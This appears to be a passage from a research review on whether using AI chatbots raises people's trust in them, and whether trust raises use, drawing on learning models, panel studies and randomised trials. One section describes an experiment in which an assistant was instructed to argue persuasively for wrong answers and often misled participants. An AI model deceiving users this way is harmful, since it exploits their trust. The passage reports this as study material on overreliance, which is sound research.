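*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter reviewing later research, uses this asymmetry to explain mistrust and notes that even a rational learner can show the bias. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who choose a disliked option less often but don't stop entirely. Denrell and March found that slower learning reduces the bias. At α = 0.05, a first wrong answer would take someone from 0.65 to about 0.62, and they would ask again. But slow learners also keep using bad tools for longer.

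AI may be especially prone to losing people's trust after an error. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people lose confidence in a forecasting algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. But Leffrang, Bösch and Müller found no such aversion immediately after bad advice in an experiment with 87 people, and their estimates suggested that appreciation of the algorithm grew over time. Their participants made a series of forecasts with the algorithm's advice, so they had a chance to see it do better after an error. Both findings could hold if errors do lasting damage mainly when people are free to stop using the algorithm.

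AI products also improve, so people who stop using them early miss the improvements. Someone who gave up on chatbots in early 2023 after one invented a reference is still judging them by a version that has since changed a great deal.

### The loop in browsing records

In *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this loop in people's browsing records. The records came from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing, and covered 11,752 Americans from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to the end of May 2023. The researchers studied the 1,344 who used ChatGPT at least twice, and fitted a *Bayesian learning model* to their choices between ChatGPT and a search engine when they wanted information.

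In this model, each person has a belief about how useful ChatGPT is to them and some uncertainty about that belief. Each use gives a noisy signal, and the belief shifts towards it. The more useful ChatGPT seems, the more often the person picks it over a search engine. The weight on each new use shrinks with experience, unlike a fixed α. The nth use gets a weight of 1 / (n + k), where k is the variance of the noise in one use divided by the variance of the person's initial belief. If k is 9, the first use gets a weight of 0.1, as in the example above, but the 91st gets only 0.01. Early answers therefore change the belief most, and a long-standing user barely reacts to one more mistake.

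People without any college education, non-white people and people who made fewer of their searches in English gained more from each use of ChatGPT, relative to a search engine, but updated their beliefs about that benefit more slowly. Men, younger people and those whose jobs involve more tasks that AI can help with also gained more per use, and they learned about the benefit faster.

Ma and colleagues simulated how two contrasting people would learn over time. The slow learner was a non-white woman aged 35 to 47 with no college education, no searches in English and a job with no exposure to AI. The fast learner was a white man under 35 with a college education, searches entirely in English and a highly exposed job. According to the main estimates, an equally surprising first use would change the fast learner's belief about fifteen times as much as the slow learner's. The researchers ran each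 case 10,000 times. They counted a person as trapped if, after a year, their chance of choosing ChatGPT was less than 1% of what it would have been had they known its true value. The slow learner was trapped much more often, even when both people got the same benefit from each use.

Ma and colleagues call this a *belief trap*, which is essentially the hot stove effect. Starting the slow learner with about 200 to 400 uses brought her risk down to roughly the fast learner's. Reading news about ChatGPT at the average rate would have taken two to four years to do the same. In the worked example, three compulsory questions were enough to get the brother past the threshold. He probably needed far fewer uses because a single ordinary session reveals little compared with a clear right or wrong answer.

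These results depend heavily on the model. Nobody asked the 1,344 people what they believed, so someone who went back to Google out of habit looks the same in the data as someone who found ChatGPT disappointing. The belief is also about usefulness, which is close to trust but not the same. The model assumes that people's experiences are accurate on average, so it can explain people who underrate ChatGPT for years, but not a public that consistently overrates it.

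### Errors that nobody notices

That assumption fails if people miss mistakes. Call the chatbot's true reliability r and the share of errors that users miss m. Every missed error counts as a success, so trust heads for

r + m × (1 − r)

With r = 0.9 and half the errors missed, trust settles at 0.95. The woman who starts at 0.8 would pass the tool's true reliability of 0.9 after about 11 questions, and her trust would keep rising. The excess trust is m × (1 − r), where m is the share of errors missed, so it is larger for worse tools. A chatbot that is right only half the time would lose every user who noticed all its mistakes, because their trust would sink towards 0.5 and fall below the threshold for using it. Users who missed half its mistakes would settle around 0.75 and keep using it.

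In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 tricky questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant to always argue for the right answer with some people and always for a wrong one with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

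Feedback did not fully protect people either. In the first experiment of the series, the last question was one each participant had felt unsure about. By then, some participants had seen their assistant get four questions in a row wrong, yet 61% of them still agreed with it.

The assistant in this experiment was unusual because it was instructed to argue for wrong answers. Its errors were also hard to spot, because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so in that respect the experiment resembles ordinary use. In many areas, such as career advice or a disagreement with a friend, nobody tells them the right answer afterward.

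Expertise may help people judge when to trust AI. In an exploratory analysis of the clinical cases, the gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations was wider among professionals with more than ten years' experience and narrower on cases that people found hard. If that holds up, trust will be most accurate among those who need the advice least. If high trust also leads people to check less, they will miss a larger share of errors and come to trust AI even more.

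### What the rule leaves out

The learning rule gives each person a single level of trust, whatever the question. It treats all errors alike, so a bad recipe counts as much as a dangerous dose. It also ignores what people hear from friends, colleagues and the news, which is how most non-users form a view of AI. Finally, it assumes that people use AI only if they trust it, but some people in KFF's poll had asked AI about their health without much trust in its answers. People like them keep gaining experience that they wouldn't get under the rule, so the hot stove effect should be weaker in practice than in the example.

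Use could also raise trust without anyone learning how reliable the AI is. People may simply become comfortable with something they use every day. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* followed 149 people for five weeks and encouraged 89 of them to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations. Attachment to AI rose significantly. Attachment isn't trust, but people who grow fond of a chatbot may well be more willing to believe its answers.

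Habit affects use more directly. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who used AI on a first set of tasks used it more on the next set, while doing the first set unaided did not reduce later use. Using AI also made people's judgment worse, leaving them less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, even on simple tasks where people tend to overestimate the time AI saves.

People may also raise their opinion of a tool to justify having chosen it. A lawyer who has chosen to use a chatbot in her practice has a reason to see its mistakes as minor. Interviews for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) fit this account. Users who felt that AI let them do more did not cut back after failures, even consequential ones. In one case, a chatbot repeatedly said the work was nearly done, then broke down ten hours before a meeting. The interviews can't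 show whether these users were excusing their own choice or had judged correctly that the benefits outweighed the failures.

These routes should have different effects. If people learn from using AI, they should end up trusting a reliable AI more than an unreliable one. Reliance followed that pattern in Jones and colleagues' experiments when participants received feedback, though mainly because it started high and fell once an assistant proved inaccurate. Familiarity should raise trust in both kinds of AI, and habit should raise use without changing trust. Self-justification requires a choice, so an experiment that randomly assigns people to use AI would probably miss it, and could find a smaller effect on trust than the same amount of use has in ordinary life.

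## What do studies that follow the same people show?

If use and trust increase each other, a panel study that measures both should be able to detect it. *An asymmetrical reinforcing spiral?* (Tsfati, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2025) analysed four waves of data on people's use of and trust in mainstream news media with random-intercept models, which separate changes in a person's use and trust from their usual levels.

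Studies of AI often track either trust or use over time, but not both. *How trust prospectively predicts perceived fairness and learning motivation* covers three waves of students' trust in AI teaching assistants, but its outcomes are how fair students find the assistants and how motivated they feel to learn. *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?* covers four waves of Chinese undergraduates' reliance on AI and their confidence in their writing, but not their trust. Fang and colleagues ran a four-week chatbot trial but asked participants about trust only at the end. Those who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it (β = 0.13), though either could have come first.

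### Fifteen days with a recipe assistant

Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion at First Sight?*, tested both directions in the Netherlands. Once a day for 15 weekdays, they invited people to chat by text with a virtual assistant that asked what they felt like eating and suggested a recipe. On days 5, 10 and 15, participants rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 7 on 11 statements about its competence, goodwill and honesty. The researchers counted the chats each person completed between questionnaires, so the measure of use did not rely on participants' memory.

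Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that more chats would raise later trust and that higher trust would lead to more chats. The random-intercept model showed no significant effect in either direction among the 242 people analyzed. Average trust barely changed across the three time points (4.76, 4.74 and 4.81), and trust was almost unrelated to the number of chats at each one (correlations of 0.01 to 0.06).

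However, use barely varied. Participants earned a bonus for completing at least 10 of the 12 chats between questionnaires, so those who had stopped trusting the recipes still had a reason to chat. On average, participants completed about 4.7 of 5 possible chats in each period. Because so many completed all 5, the researchers raised 10 to the power of each person's count before running the model. Five chats therefore counted ten times as much as four and a hundred times as much as three, so the model mostly compared people who chatted every day with everyone else.

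Ischen and colleagues may also have missed an effect because they first asked about trust on day 5. In the learning model that Ma and colleagues fitted to browsing records, a person's first few uses change their belief most, so much of the learning may have been over by then. The assistant in Ischen and colleagues' study also followed a script, so it had few chances to make the kind of mistake that lowers people's trust in a chatbot.

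The same model did show an effect of trust on how much people liked a brand of lemonade that the assistant recommended with the meal. People whose trust on day 10 was above their own average liked the brand more on day 15 (β = 0.34, standard error 0.11), but no such effect appeared between days 5 and 10. If the effect is real, trust changed how people responded to the assistant's advice but not how often they came back for it. Judging by the standard error, the study would probably have missed effects smaller than about 0.2.

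In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group found a chatbot more competent and useful from one session to the next, and felt closer to it. But every group used the chatbot, so there were no non-users to compare them with. Ratings could have risen because participants got better at asking questions, or because disappointed participants dropped out.

### Eighteen months of Chinese students

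Zhang (2026), in *From "usefulness" to "dependence"*, surveyed the same 524 students at three Chinese universities every six months from June 2024 to December 2025. All had used generative AI before the first survey, and 82% had done so for at least a month. Zhang measured trust using three statements, which said that AI's content is credible, that its platforms are secure, and that it consistently gives good answers.

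| | June 2024 | December 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.38 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 4.49 |
| Perceived usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.24 | 4.12 | 4.14 | 4.65 |

Trust fell over the first year and then recovered to slightly above where it began. Perceived usefulness fell further and regained only about half of the loss. Zhang suggests that students may have learned which tasks AI handles well, but also lists heavier coursework, new university policies and better AI models as possible causes of the later rise in perceived usefulness. Any of these could have affected trust too. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from the averages whether trust changed because students used AI or because of other changes during 2025.

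Zhang tested whether trust predicted students' later intention to keep using AI, but not the reverse. Trust in June 2024 predicted that intention in December 2025 (β = 0.40) and accounted for 14.7% of its variation. Satisfaction with AI at the second wave accounted for about a quarter of the association, so students who began with more trust may have wanted to continue partly because they enjoyed using AI more.

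This is weak evidence that trust leads to use, mainly because Zhang measured students' intention to use AI at the first wave but left it out of the analysis. Students who trusted AI in June 2024 probably already meant to keep using it, and many would still have meant to 18 months later even if their trust had no effect in the meantime. Zhang describes the result as an upper bound.

A rough calculation shows how much the omission could matter. A variable that explains 14.7% of the variation has a correlation of 0.38 with the outcome. Suppose that trust and intention correlated at 0.5 in June 2024, as trust and continued use did in Hu's survey of Chinese students, and that intention in June 2024 correlated at 0.4 with intention 18 months later, about as strongly as trust correlates with itself across Zhang's waves. The cross-lagged formula then gives

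(0.38 − 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.24

So the coefficient would shrink by more than a third, to 0.24, and some of that could still come from a stable trait that the formula doesn't remove.

Students' intention to use AI can also differ from their actual use. They can mean to keep using it and then use it less, or keep using it reluctantly because a course requires it. One of the three intention questions ("I frequently use AI for learning") is about current use, so the outcome mixes intention and use. Zhang asked about actual use at all four waves, which would be enough to test both directions with a random-intercept model, but the published analysis doesn't include that test.

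The sample also limits the result, because Zhang recruited whoever was convenient to reach, and 81% of the students were women and 96% studied humanities or social sciences. Some of the correlations are also hard to make sense of. Students who trusted AI more were more worried about its accuracy and privacy (r = 0.35). Zhang measured AI habits partly by how much students agreed that they could not do without AI, yet students with stronger habits scored lower on dependence on it (r = −0.37). A scoring mistake or careless answers could explain this, and either would cast doubt on the 0.40 as well.

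### Ten months with a favourite AI

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research institute, ran a larger panel in the United States and surveyed 1,007 people every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. Ehrhardt describes it in a conference talk, *From Creepiness to Delegation*. In each of the six waves, participants rated how useful and how creepy they found their favorite AI based on a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), how much they trusted it, and how willing they were to let AI make decisions or do particular tasks. In the last wave, they also reported how many tasks AI had completed for them.

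Ehrhardt planned to compare each person with their own average to test whether a change in perceived usefulness or creepiness comes before a change in trust, whether a change in trust comes before a change in willingness to delegate, and whether willingness leads to more delegation later. These tests cover the path from trust to use. None of them tests whether delegating more raises trust, although the one on perceived usefulness comes close.

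The institute has not published figures from these tests. A January 2026 update to its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* lists several analyses as in progress. In *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026), the institute summarises Ehrhardt's doctoral thesis, which draws on several studies. According to the summary, people who trust and accept AI do not automatically hand it tasks, and a general willingness to give responsibility to a machine matters more. People also sometimes chose AI over human experts they considered more trustworthy.

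WRKdefined's *Navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative AI*, a podcast network's summary of an article, may describe the same panel, since it also reports six waves over ten months with just over 1,000 Americans. People became less willing over time to delegate tasks to AI, especially personally meaningful ones, but their willingness to delegate professional writing held fairly steady. Those who trusted AI more were more willing to delegate throughout. The summary gives no effect sizes. If it is accurate, ten months of experience made people more selective on average, but it can't show whether they had learned where AI falls short or had lost interest.

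Asking about a favourite AI can also hide a loss of trust if people may name a new favourite at each wave. Someone who loses trust in one chatbot and switches to another will report high trust both times, so the data would not show the disappointment that made her switch.

### Trust that follows trust

A person may also come to trust AI in a different way without using it more. In *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed employees from various US industries three times and distinguished three kinds of trust. Calculative trust comes from weighing AI's likely benefits against its drawbacks. Cognitive trust is judging it competent and dependable, and affective trust is feeling comfortable with it or attached to it. The woman with the headache might start by reckoning that a chatbot is quicker than a phone call, come to think it is usually right, and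 end up feeling at ease with it.

The results fit that order. Calculative trust predicted later cognitive trust, which predicted later affective trust. The effects also ran in reverse, from affective to cognitive trust and from cognitive to calculative trust. Only calculative trust predicted critical thinking about AI. This may be because people whose trust depends on weighing benefits against drawbacks have to keep the drawbacks in mind, whereas people who feel comfortable with AI do not. If employees move from calculative to affective trust, they could lose a reason to question the system without their overall trust score changing much.

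However, Yamamoto and colleagues used a cross-lagged panel model, and in its plain version a general liking for AI could produce all of these effects. A random-intercept model on the same three waves would be a stronger test.

A stable attitude of that sort may have little to do with AI itself. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries over three waves. People with consistently higher political trust, especially trust in the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. If political trust also makes people more willing to try AI, it is a common cause of their attitudes and their use, and most questionnaires about chatbots leave it out. Using a chatbot is unlikely to change political trust much.

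Different parts of trust can also move in opposite directions, and averaging them hides both changes. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants rated AI as more reliable over three waves, while other ratings drifted down towards the middle of the scale. They remained wary of AI when it put their data at risk or when using it seemed unfair, as in academic theses.

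### Who stops answering

Every panel study loses participants, and one that follows AI users is likely to lose the disappointed ones. People who have given up on chatbots have little reason to fill in another questionnaire about them. Those who lose trust may therefore stop using AI and drop out of the study at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 people start with the same trust in a chatbot. Over six months, 500 have good experiences and gain 10 points on a 100-point scale, while 500 have bad ones and lose 10, so the average effect of using it is zero. If 80% of the satisfied people answer the second questionnaire but only 40% of the disappointed ones do, the researchers will have answers from 400 people who gained 10 points and 200 who lost 10. They will report an average rise of 3.3 points, even though they compared each person only with their own earlier score.

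Dropout makes these studies overstate how much using AI raises trust, because many of the people AI disappointed have left the study. It also makes them understate how much trust affects use, because many of the people who quit using AI after losing trust have left too.

Researchers usually check for this by comparing the people who left with those who stayed. Ischen and colleagues found no significant difference in average trust between the people they included and those they excluded. But in the example above, comparing answers to the first questionnaire would also show no difference, because all 1,000 people began alike and diverged only after the leavers had stopped answering.

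Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, reports that the US panel had 1,007 people in the first wave and 768, 658, 611, 564 and 514 in the next five. Ehrhardt counts 434 in the last wave, presumably because that analysis has stricter requirements. The people who stayed were slightly older and slightly less educated on average, and the share of women rose from 49% to 53%. At every wave, about 76% were AI users, which suggests that dropout didn't depend much on use, but people who had come to view AI less favorably may still have left faster. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use the companion chatbot Character.AI, had heavier dropout over a year.

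| Panel | Length | People at the start | People at the end | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischen and colleagues | 15 weekdays | 402 | 246 | 39% |
| US panel, from Henestrosa | 10 months | 1,007 | 514 | 49% |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About a year | 1,182 | 439 | 63% |
| Zhang | 18 months | 524 | 524 | 0% |

In the first wave, Zhang discarded or never got back 76 of 600 questionnaires, yet all 524 remaining students completed each of the three later waves. This is hard to explain. Students answered in supervised group sessions and received a small payment each time, which would reduce dropout, but over 18 months some students in any group of 524 would normally fall ill, take leave or lose patience.

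The Character.AI study shows how researchers can reduce the bias from dropout. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers kept them in the analysis with their use set to zero. The results were consistent with those for the 331 who had continued. About 25% of the returners had quit, but the share among all the original participants would be higher if quitters were less willing than others to come back. To allow for this, the researchers applied a Heckman correction, which uses the first survey to estimate how likely each person was to return and adjusts the later results. The correction is most reliable when something affects whether people return without affecting the outcome, such as how many reminders they happened to get. The study's outcome was well-being, so it does not show how many of the quitters had lost trust.

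### What the panels support together

The panel studies do not support the idea that trust simply builds up with use. Ischen and colleagues found no effect of use on trust, although they could have missed a modest one. Zhang's students trusted AI less for a year after they had already become users. Both results are compatible with use raising some people's trust and lowering others', as the interviews and learning experiments suggest.

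The evidence that trust leads to use is a little stronger than the evidence for the reverse, but it rests on Zhang's flawed coefficient and a second-hand account of the US panel. Neither shows that a person whose trust rises then uses AI more, and stable differences between people explain both about as well. Trust in the recipe assistant was stable, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.87 from one questionnaire to the next. Use of AI may be less stable. In *The dynamic relationships among AI-assisted formative assessment in music teaching, feedback literacy*, lasting differences between students accounted for 38% of the variation in how much they engaged with AI feedback. The remaining 62% mixes real change with measurement error, but it suggests that people's use would change enough for a panel to study if nobody were paying them to turn up.

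These panels also started late, since Zhang's students and most people in the US panel were already users. A study that begins after people have formed their first impressions will find that trust changes little, whatever first shaped it. Few panels begin before people's first use, though one in Denmark spans ChatGPT's launch. A better test would recruit people who have not yet tried a chatbot, count their use from the chatbot's records, and ask about their trust in it every few weeks, including after they stop using it.

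Other researchers could already do part of that work with the US panel's files, which cover behaviour as well as attitudes. They could test whether people who start using AI more than usual come to trust it more by the next wave.

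## What happens to trust when people are randomly assigned to use AI?

Only a few experiments have randomly assigned people to use AI and then asked them what they thought of it. People usually liked AI more afterward. It is harder to say whether they trusted it more, because most of the researchers asked about something else, such as how useful AI is or whether governments should limit it.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

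Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, surveyed 1,041 working-age adults in the UK in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. All had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, encouraging 504 to use ChatGPT on three work tasks and telling 537 not to use it.

Everyone first improved a rude, badly spelled email about a workplace dispute. They then judged how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answered three questions about a difficult passage adapted from a US law school admission test. The study paid a bonus to the top tenth of each group to encourage effort. Right after these tasks, both groups answered the same questions about AI. The median participant finished the survey in about 28 minutes.

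| Share who agreed, or thought it likely | Told not to use ChatGPT | Encouraged to use it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
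| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |
| I will lose my job through weak technology skills | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 |

The differences on benefits, limits and threat are statistically significant, but those on job loss are not. When Haslberger and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education and income, the rises shrank to about 6 points and the falls grew slightly.

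The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, that people who used ChatGPT would worry more about their jobs and view AI more negatively. Participants are therefore unlikely to have produced these results by giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The fall in support for government limits matters because rules on AI need public backing, though a majority of the people who used ChatGPT still wanted limits. The question also doesn't specify a type of AI, so someone who has just used a chatbot to fix an email may think of chatbots, while someone who hasn't may think of surveillance or weapons. Using ChatGPT could therefore have changed what people pictured when they read "AI" without changing their opinion of any particular system.

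None of the questions measured trust directly. The closest ones were about whether AI does more good than harm, and a person can believe that it does while doubting its answers. Participants also wrote a few sentences about what matters most in dealing with AI's effects on jobs. The overall tone was the same in both groups, but people who had used ChatGPT devoted slightly more of their text to AI's limitations (1.4 percentage points more) and slightly less to job losses. Half an hour with ChatGPT may have made people keener on AI and also a little more aware of its limitations.

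### Would the change last?

Some of the change was probably short-lived. People who used ChatGPT also placed themselves 0.33 points further left on an 11-point political scale, and political views rarely move that much in half an hour. They had just expressed more support for government retraining schemes, a result that the journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), emphasises. Haslberger and colleagues suspect that participants described themselves as more left-wing to be consistent with that support. Answers about AI may be just as easy to shift temporarily.

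About 30% of participants already used ChatGPT at least weekly. Haslberger and colleagues report results with and without them, which allows a rough estimate of how weekly users differed from everyone else in the group that worked without ChatGPT. In that group, about 43% of weekly users saw AI as a serious threat to humanity, compared with 51% of the rest. Among less frequent users, a single session with ChatGPT lowered that share by 10 points. If each session had a lasting effect even half that size, months of weekly use should have produced a gap much wider than 8 points. The gap is imprecise (anything from about zero to 17 points is plausible), but it fits a boost in trust that mostly fades.

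However, about 76% of weekly users agreed that "People like me are likely to benefit from AI," compared with 56% of everyone else. One half-hour session raised agreement in the second group by about 7 points, or about a third of the gap. Repeated use could explain the rest, but so could existing differences between people who choose to use AI weekly and people who don't.

The participants were also unusual for their time because they had ChatGPT accounts. When YouGov, the polling company that recruited them, asked 34,211 people whether they had one, only 16% did. About two thirds of the final sample were men, and almost four in five had degrees. Haslberger and colleagues argue that complete newcomers would have reacted more strongly, because the account holders already had some idea of what ChatGPT could do. Novelty may have had that effect, but people who had avoided ChatGPT may also have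 been harder to persuade. Using ChatGPT raised the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks by 10 percentage points among men and about 1 point among women, though the sample was too small to show that the effects differed.

The instruction not to use ChatGPT may itself have affected people's trust in AI. The researchers had earlier tried a comparison group that heard nothing about AI, but it gave worse answers and many people in it used ChatGPT anyway. In the final version, the comparison group was told not to use ChatGPT, though they could have opened it in another window. The experiment overstates the effect of using AI if people took the ban as a hint that using it was suspect, and understates the effect if the ban made them notice how much ChatGPT would have helped.

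The models were also early. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, cautions that ChatGPT was new in mid-2023 and that people may feel more at risk as companies adopt stronger AI.

### Three weeks with a coding assistant

In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) ran a longer trial and asked about trust directly. They recruited engineers at a large software company and excluded those who already used GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. They randomly assigned the rest to use Copilot for three weeks or to go on without it. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

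Among the 35 engineers in the Copilot group, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61. Agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Agreement that they generate correct code rose from 2.71 to 3.0, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Trust in the tools didn't change significantly.

The survey before the trial had shown the same division. Among engineers who already used Copilot regularly, 86% thought AI coding tools were useful and 72% liked using them, compared with 44% and 43% of those with little or no experience. But only about 20% of each group trusted the code. The trial moved newcomers toward the experienced users' views on usefulness and enjoyment, but changed their trust little or not at all. Using Copilot seems to have raised engineers' opinion of it without making them trust it.

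Engineers may be a special case, because running code often reveals its mistakes. One participant wrote that some suggestions "led me down the wrong path" but still offered a different way of thinking about the problem. However, code that looked right but was wrong was among the most common complaints in participants' diaries. Slightly more engineers stressed the need to verify AI's code after the trial than before it. People who regularly see a tool's errors can find it useful and still check its work, whereas someone asking a chatbot about ibuprofen gets no such reminder to check.

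The trial could easily have missed a modest effect on trust. Based on the p-value for the question about correct code, a change had to be about 0.3 points to be significant with 35 people. If the trust question was about as noisy, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.4 points. So the result rules out a rise in trust as large as the rise in liking, but not one half that size.

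Butler and colleagues left out the quarter or so of the comparison group who tried generative AI during the three weeks, and the quarter or so of the Copilot group who never used Copilot. Engineers who ignored a free tool for three weeks were probably sceptical of it, so leaving them out should make the Copilot group look more favourable than it was. Even so, trust didn't rise significantly.

Engineers in the Copilot group became more likely to say that they had a unique set of technical skills, with the average rising from 4.22 to 4.46. The average rose almost as much, from 4.23 to 4.46, among engineers who worked without Copilot. If the study had lacked this comparison group, the increase would have looked like evidence that Copilot boosts engineers' confidence. Butler and colleagues suggest that constant news about AI made engineers in both groups surer of what it couldn't do.

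### Encouraging use, and teaching it

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, used an encouragement design with econometrics students at a university in Chile. He built a version of ChatGPT around their course materials and made it available to all of them. Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third got three messages introducing the assistant and showing how to use it. About 62% of this group used it, compared with 51% of the others. The group that got the messages rated its usefulness 0.5 points higher than the others' average of 3.7 out of 10, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

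The experiment is too weak to rule out that using the assistant makes students value it, because the messages led only about 11 more in every 100 students to use it. If the messages affected ratings only through use, using the assistant raised a student's rating by an estimated 4.6 points (0.52 / 0.11), but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise larger than the scale allows.

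Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again and sent about half of them advice on using the assistant as a tutor. The messages told them to ask for step-by-step reasoning, gave them prompts for practice questions and feedback, and encouraged them to verify its answers. The advice raised how highly students rated the assistant by 1.4 points out of 10, or 0.38 standard deviations, and raised final exam grades by about 0.2 standard deviations.

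Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than getting students to use the tool. The exam results support that, but the ratings are less clear. Guidance raised ratings by 0.9 points more than encouragement did, but that difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. Guidance also raised use by 11 percentage points, so greater use may explain part of the increase in ratings. The ratings also measure usefulness, which is a poor substitute for trust, since the engineers came to find Copilot more useful without trusting it more.

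### Working for an algorithm

People also encounter AI when someone else uses it to make decisions about them. In February 2023, the political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested how this affects attitudes by hiring Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post small paid jobs. They invited 2,375 workers, and 1,502 completed the last of three surveys.

After the first survey, workers could go on to one of two jobs. One paid $3 and was supposed to suit people who saw the bigger picture, and the other paid $1. Three days later, the researchers told some workers that they had the $3 job and others that they were less suitable for it. They told some that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a member of staff had. In fact, the researchers had assigned the jobs at random, and both jobs were the same task, rating experts' comments from very negative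 to very positive.

The final survey came four to seven days later and appeared to be from a different employer. It asked whether workers would support using predictive algorithms instead of officials for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and sending out police patrols. Neither having an algorithm as a boss nor losing the better job because of its decision changed their answers. The algorithm's estimated effects on the researchers' standardised index of support were between 0.001 and 0.010, and none was statistically significant.

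Workers were less satisfied and put in less effort when they thought an algorithm had assigned them. Many of those who complained about the decision blamed the algorithm, and one wrote that it "doesn't know me personally". But they didn't carry this reaction over to parole or policing.

Reading about AI did change workers' views. Margalit and Raviv also randomised the comments that workers rated, so that some read mostly positive predictions about AI, some read mostly negative ones and others read about fashion. Workers who read the positive comments moved about 0.044 towards supporting algorithms, and the effect was still there days later. The largest estimate for the effect of having an algorithmic boss was 0.010, with a plausible upper limit of about 0.025, a little over half the effect of the positive comments. The comments also changed the views of people who were initially sceptical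 of AI.

This looks inconsistent with the British experiment, where people were less worried about AI's threat to humanity right after using ChatGPT to edit an email. The delay before the final survey doesn't explain the difference, because Margalit and Raviv found no effect of the algorithmic boss right after the task either. A more likely reason is that ChatGPT helped the British participants with something they were trying to do, whereas the algorithm only judged the Americans. The survey questions also differed, and someone can come to see AI as less threatening in general but still not want it to decide who gets parole.

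### Comparing two kinds of trust

Researchers can also find a rise in trust because they asked a different question the second time. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people how much they trusted automated agents in general. The participants then talked to a chatbot about work stress, a nightmare and leading a team while adjusting its personality with sliders, and afterwards rated their trust in that chatbot. The average rating was 3.57 before and 3.85 after, and the researchers concluded that interacting with the chatbot had increased trust.

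The two scores measure different things. Suppose a woman rates her trust in doctors in general at 3.6, then sees her own doctor and rates her trust in that doctor at 3.9. She may have trusted her own doctor more all along. Similarly, the participants could have trusted a chatbot like this one at 3.85 before they started, and 59 of the 60 had used chatbots before. The difference between the scores is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that shows only that the two ratings differ, not that using the chatbot raised trust.

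Asking both questions at both times would help. People can't rate a chatbot they have never seen, but they can read a short description and say how much they expect to trust it. A second group that spent the same hour doing something else would show whether scores rise anyway, as the engineers' confidence in their skills did.

*SRLAgent* (2025) measured trust before and after people learned with a game-like assistant built on a language model, a reduced version of it, or multimedia materials. Trust rose from 4.66 to 4.91 among people who used the full assistant, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. Trust barely changed in the two comparison groups. A larger sample and a direct test of whether the groups differed would show whether the assistant had any effect on trust.

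### Trials that last for weeks

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had 981 participants, far more than the Copilot trial. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and of conversation, not how much people used it. They asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day, but participants chose how long to spend, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. The finding that heavier users were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot is therefore a comparison between people who chose to use it a lot and people who didn't. About half of the participants had already been using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so for many of them the extra five minutes changed little.

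Trust wasn't the trial's subject either. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers registered two questions in advance. They asked whether voice and text lead to different levels of loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use, and whether personal and other conversations do.

The random assignment affected how long people used ChatGPT, with the engaging-voice group averaging 6.2 minutes a day and the typing group 4.4. But comparing the groups can't isolate the effect of use on trust. If the engaging-voice group had ended up trusting ChatGPT more, the reason could have been the extra 1.8 minutes, the voice itself, or both, since a warm, expressive voice could raise trust even among people who spent no longer talking to it.

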